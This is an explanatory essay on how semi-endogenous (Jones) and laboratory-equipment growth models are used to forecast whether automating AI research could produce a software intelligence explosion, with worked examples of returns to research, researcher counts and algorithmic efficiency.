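# Does AI progress depend on the number of researchers? Semi-endogenous and laboratory-equipment growth models

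## What growth models describe and why AI forecasters use them

Growth models are systems of equations that economists use to explain why output per person keeps rising over decades. AI forecasters have borrowed them to estimate whether progress would speed up briefly, permanently, or without limit if an AI laboratory could suddenly run a million AI researchers. Nobody has tried this, so the forecasters reason from the past. They look at how fast AI improved, ask what drove the improvement, and work out what much more of the same driver would do.

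The answer depends mostly on the second step. Suppose a technology doubled in quality every year for ten years. If the same hundred people did all the work, a fixed staff can sustain yearly doubling, and a larger staff ought to do better. But if the staff also doubled every year, to about a hundred thousand by the end, the record is much less encouraging, because each doubling in quality took twice as many people as the one before. A forecaster who underestimates how fast past research effort grew will therefore overestimate what a million extra researchers could do.

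### Technology and its rate of growth

The level of technology, usually written A, measures how much an economy can produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. Economists picture it as a stock of ideas, such as designs, recipes and methods. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year. A single invention that raises A by half does so permanently, but if nothing else changes, the growth rate then returns to what it was before.

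These models treat ideas as special because any number of people can use the same idea at once. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that giving a million workers computers takes a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. US income per person has grown by around 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a roughly twentyfold rise.

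The *idea production function* is the equation that gives the rate of technical progress from the research input and the current level of technology. The research input is whatever the equation treats as driving progress, such as researchers, spending, computing power or a mix. The equation includes the level of technology because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier to find or leave fewer to find. AI research has already used up some of its easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, which a laboratory can do only once. Most AI forecasts use a form of the equation that Jones published in 1995, in which ideas get harder to find as they accumulate.

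An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one per cent change in another, with everything else fixed. If the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers is 0.5, one per cent more researchers produce half a per cent more progress, and a laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its pace. This elasticity is called lambda, and it falls below one when researchers duplicate each other's work. A second number, beta, measures how much harder proportional progress gets as technology advances. If beta is 0.5, a technology that is four times as advanced improves at half the percentage rate for the same effort.

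A *balanced growth path* is a state in which technology and research input each grow at a constant rate, say 2 per cent a year for technology and 4 per cent for researchers, year after year. Forecasters care about it because it makes the past easy to read. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that on such a path two growth rates are enough to measure the *returns to research*: divide the growth of technology by the growth of research input. Here that gives one half. (Whether AI research has been on anything like a balanced path is another matter.)

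Growth itself comes in several shapes, and the words for them have exact meanings.

- **Exponential growth** has a constant growth rate. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 doubles every year.
- **Slower-than-exponential growth** has a falling growth rate. The series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 never stops rising, but its yearly growth drops from 100 per cent to 50, then 33, then 25.
- **Hyperbolic growth** has doubling times that shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. A technology that starts at 1 and reaches 2 after 12 months, 4 after 18, 8 after 21 and 16 after 22 and a half would be infinite at month 24.

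No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve can describe only a limited period of history, and something outside the equation has to end the hyperbolic growth. Growth can also accelerate forever without being hyperbolic. Trammell and Korinek (2023), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, gives an example in which robots build more robots and get better at it, so their number doubles in the first year and triples in the second. If the multiplier keeps rising by one each year, the number of robots goes 1, 2, 6, 24, which eventually outgrows any exponential but is finite on every date.

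Growth theory developed to explain exponential growth, which tends to seem natural. Trammell and Korinek call it a recent anomaly in the longer history, since world growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. That doesn't make another acceleration likely, but it does mean we shouldn't rule one out just because exponential growth seems natural.

### Algorithmic efficiency as the technology of AI

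An AI system gets better when its developers use more computing power ("compute") or use it more efficiently. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given AI capability, so a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute is ten times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year.

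Forecasters use this quantity for A, and it fits fairly well. A better training method is an idea in the economist's sense, since a laboratory can apply it on ten chips or ten million without inventing it again. It multiplies the usefulness of compute much as technology multiplies the usefulness of labour. The quantity also has meaningful units, unlike economy-wide technology. Because hardware and algorithms enter the calculation separately, forecasters can ask what research could achieve if the stock of chips stopped growing. The product of the two is *effective compute*, which the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define as compute times the quality of AI algorithms.

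The fit is imperfect because matching GPT-2 with fewer resources is different from building a model with capabilities GPT-2 could never have had. Cunningham and colleagues concede that a fuller measure would have to cover what models can do in practice and how algorithmic gains vary with the scale of training. "Compute" also has several meanings, and a result about one kind may not apply to another. Training compute creates a model, experimental compute is used for trial runs and tests, and inference compute runs the finished model, including any copies of it that do research. Tadepalli models only inference compute, and uses "effective compute" to mean the research labour that the chips supply.

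### Takeoff and the software intelligence explosion

A takeoff forecast estimates how quickly AI will go from being useful to being able to do nearly everything. The start and end points vary. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. In his definition, AI can readily automate a task if it is good enough to do it and there is enough compute to run a copy in place of every human who does it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses a later period, from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson prefers the earlier period because he thinks there is more disagreement about it.

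A forecast of how fast AI improves can be right even if AI's effects on the world lag by years.

Growth theory supplies the equations that link research input to progress in such a forecast. The forecaster needs a growth rate for research input, an elasticity that converts the input into progress, and a rate at which returns diminish. If humans and AIs share the work, the forecaster also needs the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson took his equations for future software and hardware progress from growth theory, and later forecasters have mostly done the same. This is sensible given the lack of a better option, but the evidence for the numbers that go into the equations is weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence, and identifies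 the returns to research as the core parameter.

The possibility that makes these forecasts urgent is older than the models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine able to surpass humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

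Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. The better machine is also harder to improve, because its predecessor has already found the easier improvements. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck in some other input could stop the explosion. *Full automation*, the point at which AI can do every research task that human AI researchers do, does not guarantee an explosion either. It closes the loop from AI to AI research, but the loop speeds up only if each round of improvement adds more research than the next round requires.

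A *software intelligence explosion* is AI progress that keeps accelerating through better algorithms alone, with the stock of computing hardware fixed. Tadepalli also holds the number of human researchers fixed, so that any acceleration must come from the feedback loop itself. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and call the milder case "self-sustaining acceleration". In Tadepalli's model the two are equivalent, because any lasting acceleration takes capabilities to infinity in finite time. Acceleration that sustains itself today may still fade. For example, if a piece of software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast.

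### Two choices that the debate often merges

Arguments about whether AI progress "depends on the number of researchers" usually mix two questions. The first is whether the input that counts is people or output, in the form of spending, equipment and compute. The second is how fast returns diminish as technology advances. A forecaster can answer either question without answering the other, and a toy example shows how much each matters. In the example, A starts at 1 and there is one unit of research input. Each unit of input adds a fixed amount to A every year in the left-hand column (a beta of one) and a fixed percentage in the right-hand column (a beta of zero). The example assumes that nobody duplicates anyone else's work.

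| Research input | Fixed amount per unit of input | Fixed percentage per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| A constant number of researchers | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Output, which rises in step with A | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 6, 42 |

Moving across a row changes how fast returns diminish. Moving down a column changes the input, which has just as large an effect because output grows with technology while a constant staff stays the same size. The bottom-right series becomes hyperbolic if progress happens continuously instead of in yearly steps.

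The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 appears twice in the table, and it would appear a third time if the staff in the top left-hand cell doubled every year, adding 1, then 2, then 4. Steady exponential progress is therefore compatible with a fixed staff and no diminishing returns, with a growing staff and strong diminishing returns, or with research that uses output as its input. *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* attributes the first case to the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which the growth rate is proportional to the amount of research. The second is the semi-endogenous account. The third is the linear laboratory-equipment model, which derives from one of the two specifications of the research sector in Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990), *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*.

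These three explanations of the same past give different predictions for a million AI researchers. Suppose a thousand researchers have been adding one unit a year, and a laboratory replaces them with a million. If each researcher adds a fixed amount, A goes from 1 to 1,001, 2,001 and then 3,001, so it grows about a thousandfold in the first year, doubles in the second and rises by about half in the third. Growth speeds up only briefly, but the gain in level is permanent. If each researcher adds a fixed percentage, the growth rate is permanently a thousand times higher. If ideas come from output, a million researchers raise A only by adding to output.

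Progress without limit also requires the research input to rise with A, and automation might make that happen. Better algorithms do not add human researchers, but they can add AI researchers, because a more efficient model allows the same chips to run more copies. Tadepalli likens this effect to population growth. Provided that gains in training carry over to running the models, the research input then rises without new hires or chips, and AI research moves from the top row of the table to the bottom one. If the number of researchers doubles whenever A doubles, a beta of one makes progress exactly exponential. The growth rate rises over time if beta is slightly lower and falls if it is slightly higher, so small disagreements about past returns lead to large disagreements about future progress.

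*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes a feedback loop in which higher output funds more research. A model therefore need not choose between people and output as the input that matters. Even ordinary research rarely depends on people alone. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* notes that it may also require technical equipment and laboratory facilities, among other things.

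Counting researchers is also a simplification, whichever row of the table one prefers. A million of them may get in each other's way, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes cases in which limits on parallel work slow or prevent an explosion. The same article notes that AI could speed up research without adding researchers, for instance by developing better research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) much faster than people do. Tadepalli doubts that quantity can always replace quality. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and it is hard to disagree. If the million AI researchers are more like the students than like Radford, a forecast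 that simply adds them up will overstate what they can do.

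## The semi-endogenous model, in which progress needs ever more researchers

The semi-endogenous model began as a repair to a simpler one. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treats technology as a count of designs for new goods. Researchers produce new designs from their own skills and the designs that already exist, according to the equation

dA/dt = δ × L × A

Here dA/dt is the number of new designs per year, A is the number of existing designs, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is. Instead of a headcount, Romer uses human capital, meaning people weighted by their education and training. The two measures are equivalent if all researchers are equally skilled.

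The A on the right-hand side represents what researchers learn from earlier work. Romer compares an engineer working today with one who had the same schooling a hundred years ago. Today's engineer is more productive because she can draw on a century of solved design problems. In the equation, a researcher with twice as many designs to learn from produces twice as many new ones. Since the stock is also twice as large, the percentage increase is the same as before. Dividing both sides by A shows this directly:

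growth rate of A = δ × L

A constant number of researchers therefore produces exponential growth forever, and doubling that number permanently doubles the growth rate. This second prediction is called the *scale effect*.

Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth in his model depends on exact proportionality to A, and called such growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He assumed proportionality partly because it made the algebra easier and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He left open whether they eventually would.

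The scale effect implies that technology grows faster as the number of researchers rises. Suppose technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the number of researchers at 4 per cent. After fifty years there are about seven times as many researchers, so technology should be growing at about 14 per cent a year. Romer's paper holds human capital fixed, so it doesn't predict this acceleration. Actual growth has not accelerated anything like this much. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) puts growth in US income per person at 1.75 per cent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 per cent from 1950 to 1994.

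### Two exponents

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the scale effect is inconsistent with the record of the industrialised economies, and modified Romer's model to remove it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the modified equation as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A, L and δ mean the same as in Romer's equation, and the exponents λ and β weaken its two proportionalities. Setting λ to one and β to zero gives Romer's equation.

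The duplication that lowers lambda arises only among people who work at the same time, since later researchers can read what earlier ones found. If lambda is below one, a large staff working for one year is therefore less productive than a small staff working for many years, even if the total hours are the same.

Beta combines two opposing effects. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls the first "standing on shoulders", meaning that past discoveries make today's researchers more effective, as in Romer's example of the engineer. The second is "fishing out". If a pond starts with only a hundred fish, each one is harder to catch than the last, and researchers may likewise find the most obvious ideas first. Beta measures only the net effect, so a positive beta means that old ideas help researchers too little to keep the percentage growth rate constant with a constant staff, not that old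 ideas are useless.

"Ideas get harder to find" can therefore mean that a given percentage improvement takes more work than it used to or, in a stronger sense, that even a given absolute improvement does. The table shows what happens to a constant staff when the level of technology doubles.

| Beta | New ideas per year | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Romer) | double | does not change |
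| 0.5 | rise by 41 per cent | falls by 29 per cent |
| 1 | do not change | halves |
| 3 | fall to a quarter | falls to an eighth |

The weaker sense requires only that beta be above zero, while the stronger one requires it to be above one. Jones's 2021 review finds that a beta of about 3 roughly fits the US economy if lambda is one, which is well within the stronger sense. Individual technologies can have quite different values, and there is no reason to assume that 3 applies to AI. It is used here only as a convenient number for examples.

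### The steady growth rate

Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

The growth rate rises with the number of researchers and falls as technology improves. On a balanced growth path the growth rate is constant, so these two effects must cancel, which happens when L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate.

The rest needs only one rule, which is that raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. If L grows at 4 per cent a year, L squared grows at 8 per cent. So L^λ grows at lambda times the growth rate of researchers, and A^β grows at beta times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

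β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of L

and therefore

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of L

The fraction λ ÷ β is r, the returns to research, so two growth rates are enough to measure it. The productivity constant δ no longer appears in the formula. A field with brilliant researchers has a higher level of technology than a field with mediocre ones, but both settle at the same growth rate if r and the growth of the staff are the same.

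Suppose that the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and r is one third, as it is when lambda is one and beta is 3. Technology then grows exponentially at a steady rate of about 1.3 per cent a year. The number of researchers doubles about every 17 years, while technology takes 52 years to double. Each doubling of technology therefore requires an eightfold increase in the number of researchers.

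The economy also tends towards this path if it starts somewhere else. If technology is growing at 3 per cent, A^β grows at 9 per cent while L^λ grows at only 4. The growth rate of technology falls by about 5 per cent in the first year, from 3 per cent to roughly 2.85, and keeps falling until it settles at 1.3. If technology starts out growing more slowly than 1.3 per cent, its growth rate rises.

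An estimate of r can be wrong if it is made before this convergence is complete. If technology were growing at 3 per cent and the number of researchers at 4 per cent, a forecaster who divided the first rate by the second would get 0.75, more than twice the true value of one third. This method works only when both growth rates have been stable for long enough.

The ratio r also does not determine lambda and beta separately. A lambda of 0.5 with a beta of 1.5 gives the same r, and the same growth rate year after year, as a lambda of 1 with a beta of 3. Growth in the two cases differs only when something disturbs this steady growth.

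### When the number of researchers stops growing, or jumps

If hiring stops, L^λ stays where it is while A^β continues to rise, so the growth rate falls. It never reaches zero, and technology has no ceiling. If g is the growth rate on the day hiring stops, the growth rate t years later is

g ÷ (1 + β × g × t)

In the example, beta times g is 4 per cent, so growth falls to half its original rate after 25 years, a third after 50 and a fifth after 100. Technology takes 175 years to double and another 1,400 to double again. Ord makes the general point that diminishing returns rule out even exponential growth when the population is constant.

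On a balanced path, beta times g equals lambda times the old growth rate of researchers. How quickly progress slows therefore depends on how fast the staff was growing before it stopped. If a field's staff had been growing at 40 per cent a year instead of 4, its rate of progress would halve two and a half years after the staff stopped growing (again with a lambda of one). Rapid past progress that relied on rapid hiring is therefore weak evidence that progress will stay rapid without it.

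A sudden increase in the number of researchers speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose the number jumps tenfold overnight and then goes back to growing at 4 per cent a year. With a lambda of one, technology at once grows ten times as fast, at 13.3 per cent a year. But this faster progress also makes new ideas harder to find more quickly, so the growth rate falls back towards 1.3 per cent. The table compares this case with three others. All four start on the balanced path, with a lambda of one and a beta of 3.

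| Years after the change | Staff keeps growing at 4 per cent | Staff frozen | Tenfold jump, then 4 per cent growth | Tenfold jump, then frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.95% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 0.67% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 0.44% | 1.5% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 0.27% | 1.4% | 0.33% |
| Level of technology after 100 years (start = 1) | 3.8 | 1.7 | 8.1 | 3.4 |

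The growth rate returns to normal, but the level of technology stays higher than it would have been. Jones's review derives the general result that on a balanced growth path the level of technology is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power r. With r equal to one third, ten times as many researchers therefore raise the level of technology permanently by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15. Increasing the number of researchers tenfold would have taken 58 years at 4 per cent growth a year, so the sudden increase eventually puts technology 58 years ahead of where it would have been.

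The last column shows what happens if a laboratory increases its research staff tenfold once and never expands it again. Technology improves very quickly at first, but after a century it has reached only 3.4, compared with 3.8 under steady hiring without the jump. With a lambda of one, the level of technology depends on the total number of researcher-years that have gone into it, and over a century a staff that grows at 4 per cent a year contributes more of them than a constant staff ten times its initial size.

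Duplication slows the burst but does not change where it ends. With a lambda of 0.5 and a beta of 1.5, r is still one third, and a tenfold jump followed by 4 per cent growth still produces a permanent gain of a factor of 2.15. However, growth at first rises to only 4.2 per cent, and the adjustment takes twice as long. Two forecasters who agree on r can therefore disagree sharply about the first few years, which may be the years they care about most.

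These results also give the model different policy implications from Romer's. If a government research subsidy permanently doubles the share of workers who do research, the growth rate doubles permanently in Romer's model, whereas in Jones's it rises only for a while and technology ends up 26 per cent higher than it would have been (if r is one third). Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that the size of the economy still affects the level of income in his model, but not the long-run growth rate.

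### Why population limits growth

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of people go into research, and that share cannot pass 100 per cent. Suppose 1 per cent of the population does research, the number of researchers grows at 4 per cent a year and the population grows at 1 per cent. After about 150 years, everyone would be a researcher. The share would presumably level off long before then, because people are needed for other work, such as growing food. After that, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. With an r of one third, technology growth slows from 1.3 per cent a year to 0.3 per cent.

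This claim is about the very long run, and Jones does not think it describes recent history. In his review, he attributes only about 20 per cent of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and most of the rest to rising educational attainment, better allocation of workers, and a rising share of the world's people working in research. None of these can continue indefinitely, so he thinks US growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years.

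The relevant population is also larger than any one country's. As Jones notes, Luxembourg does not rely only on ideas from Luxembourgers, and its growth rate does not depend on its birth rate. An AI laboratory likewise learns from papers and code that other people publish, so counting only its own staff leaves out part of the research input.

Jones thinks that making researchers more skilled, without adding more of them, is unlikely to be enough to sustain progress. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, twenty years of it make every researcher permanently better by a fixed factor, which has the same effect as a one-off jump in the number of researchers. To replace growth in numbers, skill would have to grow exponentially from one generation to the next. Someone whose parents had twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much per hour of school,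 and Jones sees essentially no evidence for that.

Jones's own model also requires exponential growth, in this case of the population. He defends this by arguing that people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their number, and that nothing comparable is true of schooling or ideas. That explains why population growth can be exponential, but not why it should continue, and his review lists slowing or even negative population growth among the reasons to expect slower progress.

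Other economists have tried to avoid this conclusion by changing the model. In several papers from the late 1990s, a larger population creates proportionally more kinds of product, and each kind needs its own research. Doubling the number of researchers also doubles the number of products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Growth can continue with a constant population, and doubling the population does not double the growth rate. In a 1998 paper, Jones objects that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. If products multiply more slowly, the scale effect returns, and if they multiply faster, growth again depends on population growth. The models also keep Romer's assumption that ideas within each product line do not get harder to find. Jones's objection seems strong, though it doesn't rule out a mechanism that keeps the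 number of products proportional to the population.

Explicit models linking population to growth are older than any of these papers. *Growth and Ideas* traces them to Edmund Phelps in 1966 and William Nordhaus in 1969. Nordhaus called the link a "peculiar result". Phelps came to believe it, and wrote in 1968 that he would not go back and halve the past population because he feared losing Mozart.

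### What changes if machines do the research

If progress needs ever more researchers and is limited by the supply of people, a machine that can do a researcher's job removes that limit. With an r of one third, technology that grows by 10 per cent a year requires 30 per cent more researchers every year. No human population could supply that for long, but a company that runs AI researchers on chips might. Jones is pessimistic about a shrinking human population because of this equation, but the same equation allows very fast growth under automation. In his review, he names AI that replaces people in research as something that could raise the growth rate.

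The feedback loop from better algorithms to more AI researchers may have a precedent. Ord reads Jones's 1995 paper as suggesting that technology allowed the human population to grow exponentially, and that this growth drove technology. In the paper's abstract, Jones describes population growth as something economists usually treat as determined outside the model. On Ord's account, machines would speed up an old feedback loop that used to work through food and births, whereas in the model as Jones set it out, they would create a new one.

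If AI replaces only some researchers, the work it can't do may still limit growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that essential tasks that are hard to improve may constrain growth more than the tasks we do well. They find that such tasks can prevent explosive growth even when AI produces ideas. Trammell and Korinek think that automating research alone may speed up growth if automated research turns out to be highly parallelisable, but that growth rates could remain bounded if basic constraints on the research process persist.

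### Symbols that change meaning between papers

Many papers write the exponent on A as φ (phi) instead of 1 − β. Romer's case is φ = 1, and β = 3 is the same as φ = −2. The signs are easy to confuse, because a higher β or a lower φ means that ideas get harder to find faster. Jones has used both versions, and his 1998 paper also uses β for something else, the rate at which the variety of products grows with the population.

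The letter r is easier to confuse, because its definition varies. Here it means lambda divided by beta. Ord defines it as one plus lambda minus beta, which is the exponent on A once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. With a lambda of one and a beta of 0.5, the first definition gives 2 and Ord's gives 1.5. With the same lambda and a beta of 3, they give one third and minus one. Both equal one when lambda equals beta, and each is above one whenever the other is, so either can be used to check whether r exceeds one. But multiplying Ord's 1.5 by the growth rate of researchers gives the wrong growth rate for technology.

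Even with the same definition, r depends on how a paper measures technology. If one forecaster uses A and another uses A squared, the second sees technology growing twice as fast from the same research, and so reports a beta half as large and an r twice as large. Their estimates are comparable only after conversion to the same measure of technology.

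## The laboratory-equipment model, in which progress is bought with output

Research needs equipment as well as people. Rivera-Batiz and Romer wrote down two equations for it, because they thought that neither described research completely. One is Romer's equation, in which researchers learn from existing designs. The other, which they call the "lab equipment" specification, treats research like any other kind of production. It uses skilled workers, unskilled workers and capital goods (they mention personal computers and oscilloscopes) in the same proportions as a factory does. If the economy makes one unit less of ordinary goods, it frees the inputs for a fixed number of new designs. Designs therefore have a constant price in goods, and progress depends only on how much output the economy gives up to pay for it:

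dA/dt = η × X

X is the output spent on research each year, and η (eta) is the number of designs that one unit of output buys.

Economists usually cite the Rivera-Batiz and Romer paper by its 1991 journal version, and the equation has since become textbook material. Acemoglu (2016) uses it as the first model of endogenous technological change in his MIT lectures, *14.452 Economic Growth*. Groth (2015), in *The lab-equipment model*, traces it to a 1987 paper by Romer and explains that the name refers to research using no labour directly.

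The level of technology does not appear on the right-hand side, so knowing earlier designs does not help a researcher find the next one. This is hard to believe of real laboratories, and Groth calls the related assumption that a laboratory learns nothing from its own past work "quite drastic". The model can still produce exponential growth, because better technology raises output, which funds more research.

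### From spending to growth

New designs in this model are new kinds of machine, and workers produce more when they have a wider range of specialised machines. In Acemoglu's version each worker uses one unit of every kind, so output is proportional to the number of kinds times the number of workers. With suitable units, output is A × L, where L is now the whole working population and not just the researchers. If the economy spends a fixed share s of its output on research, then X = s × A × L, and

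dA/dt = η × s × L × A

Dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = η × s × L

A constant population therefore produces constant growth forever. If the growth rate is 2 per cent, doubling either the population or the share of output spent on research permanently raises the rate to 4 per cent. This is the same scale effect as in Romer's model, and it implies that growth keeps accelerating as the population rises. Acemoglu lists this among the problems with such models, along with the fact that larger countries don't necessarily grow faster.

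The fixed share is a simplification. In Acemoglu's full model, households decide how much to save, and their savings pay for research. A larger population makes each new machine more profitable, and the interest rate rises in proportion to the population. Households save more when the interest rate is high. The growth rate is the gap between the interest rate and households' rate of impatience, divided by a number that measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. With an interest rate of 6 per cent, impatience of 2 per cent and a value of 2 for that number, the economy grows at 2 per cent. If the population doubles, the interest rate rises to 12 per cent and growth to 5 per cent. Growth more than doubles because households also raise the share of output that goes to research by a quarter.

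In the laboratory-equipment model, a tenfold jump in the share of output spent on research immediately makes growth ten times as fast. The faster growth is permanent, unlike the burst in Jones's model, because technology and the research budget rise together.

### Why the source of the input matters

The growth rate is δ × L in Romer's model and η × s × L in the laboratory-equipment model. The formulas look almost identical, but the economics behind them differs. In the laboratory-equipment model, Romer's engineer has learned nothing useful from earlier designs, but she works in a richer economy that can afford more research. Better technology raises output, which pays for more research, which improves technology further. This feedback loop exists even when humans do all the work. If the input to research is people rather than output, the loop exists only if better technology also leads to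 more people. Acemoglu points out that if research depends on a scarce input such as scientists, growth can continue only if past research keeps making them more productive.

Rivera-Batiz and Romer compare the two versions by imagining two identical, previously isolated countries that begin to trade goods but not ideas. In the version based on people, designers can now sell to a market twice the size, which makes research more rewarding, but factories also have twice as many kinds of machine and can pay skilled workers twice as much. Nobody has a reason to change jobs, so the countries get richer without growing any faster in the long run. Growth speeds up permanently only if they also exchange ideas. In the laboratory-equipment version, trade in goods alone raises growth as much as a full merger of the two economies would, and exchanging ideas adds nothing. Access to competitors' published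 papers would likewise matter a great deal to an AI laboratory in the version based on people, but not at all in the laboratory-equipment version.

The two versions are harder to tell apart in historical data. In Acemoglu's model, wages rise in proportion to technology. A research budget that is a fixed share of output does too, so if it is all spent on salaries, it employs the same number of people every year. If we measure research by real spending, research input and technology both grow at 2 per cent, which makes the returns to research, r, equal to one. Measured by the number of people, research input is constant while technology grows steadily, which is Romer's case, with a beta of zero and an infinite r. The same history gives both values, so an estimate of r is meaningless until we know which input it refers to.

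### Why the linear equation means an r of one

The equation also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on where the spending comes from. Dividing it by A gives

growth rate of A = η × X ÷ A

Technology's growth rate is constant only if technology and spending grow at the same rate. Suppose spending (X) grows by 10 per cent a year while technology (A) starts out growing at 2 per cent. Because X rises faster than A, technology's growth rate increases to about 4 per cent after ten years, 7.5 per cent after twenty-five and 9.7 per cent after fifty. If technology starts out growing faster than spending, its growth slows instead.

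The linear equation is a special case of Jones's 1995 equation, with X in place of the number of researchers. Lambda is one because doubling spending doubles progress. Beta is also one because the linear equation has no factor of A, so the exponent in Jones's factor A^(1−β) must be zero. So r is one, and technology eventually grows at the same rate as research input.

An r of one does not imply that lambda and beta are both one, because they could both be 0.5. With a lambda of 0.5, a tenfold increase in spending at first speeds up progress by a factor of 3.2, compared with ten when lambda is one.

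Under the linear equation, each further percentage gain in technology takes more spending, so percentage growth falls every year unless the research budget keeps up with technology. The same is true of the models of creative destruction in Acemoglu's lectures, in which each better machine replaces an older one. A unit of research spending is half as likely to succeed on a machine that is already twice as good. But success improves a machine by a fixed percentage, which is twice as large in absolute terms on the better machine. The two effects cancel, so average quality rises by a fixed amount per unit of spending, as in the linear equation.

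### When growth needs a rising population again

Nothing about using output as the input requires the equation to be linear. Suppose that research projects duplicate each other, so that progress is proportional to X^λ with lambda below one. Substituting s × A × L for X and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = η × (s × L)^λ ÷ A^(1−λ)

Technology now appears in the denominator. With a constant population, growth slows as technology improves, because the research budget still grows with technology but no longer buys proportionally more progress. Steady growth requires L^λ to grow as fast as A^(1−λ), so

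growth rate of A = λ ÷ (1 − λ) × growth rate of the population

If lambda is 0.5, technology grows only as fast as the population. If lambda is 0.9, it grows nine times as fast.

In the general case, beta can also differ from one. Trammell and Korinek derive this case for an economy in which capital, which grows with output, has replaced people in research. The growth rate of technology is proportional to L^λ × A^(λ−β). When lambda is smaller than beta, steady growth again requires a growing population, and technology grows at λ ÷ (β − λ), or r ÷ (1 − r), times the rate of population growth. When people are the input, the multiple is just r. The table compares the two cases for a population that grows by 1 per cent a year.

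| Returns to research (r) | Growth of technology, people as input | Growth of technology, output as input |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1 | 1% | rises without limit |

When r is low, the choice of input makes little difference. If r is one third, the feedback from output to research raises long-run growth by half, which in this example is less than 0.2 percentage points. When r is close to one, the choice of input matters more than anything else in the model. If r is above one, growth is hyperbolic even with a constant population.

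The two choices give four kinds of model. If the population stays the same, doubling the level of technology doubles the number of new ideas per year in the linear column and less than doubles it in the diminishing column.

| Research input | Linear: a constant population is enough for steady growth | Diminishing: steady growth needs a growing population |
|---|---|---|
| People | Romer's 1990 model, which is also the other model in Rivera-Batiz and Romer. dA/dt = δ × L × A | Jones's 1995 model. dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), with beta above zero |
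| Output | The laboratory-equipment model of Rivera-Batiz and Romer and Acemoglu, and the models of creative destruction. dA/dt = η × X | Automated research in Trammell and Korinek. dA/dt = η × X^λ × A^(1−β), with beta above lambda |

Beta is zero in the top left-hand cell and one in the bottom left-hand cell. When the research input is people, a constant population can sustain exponential growth only if ideas don't get harder to find. When research uses output instead, the same population can sustain that growth even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the extra output offsets the extra difficulty.

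### Reading the equation for an AI laboratory

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and X can be either experimental compute or real research spending (spending adjusted for changes in prices). The choice matters because compute gets cheaper. Suppose each year a laboratory doubles its spending, the price of compute halves, and efficiency doubles. If the laboratory spends all the money on compute, the amount it buys quadruples each year. Then r is one relative to spending but a half relative to compute, so the linear equation can fit either measure but not both.

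Whichever input the linear equation uses, steady growth in algorithmic efficiency of a factor of 2.5 a year requires the input to grow at the same rate. If the input stopped growing, the growth rate of efficiency would halve in about thirteen months.

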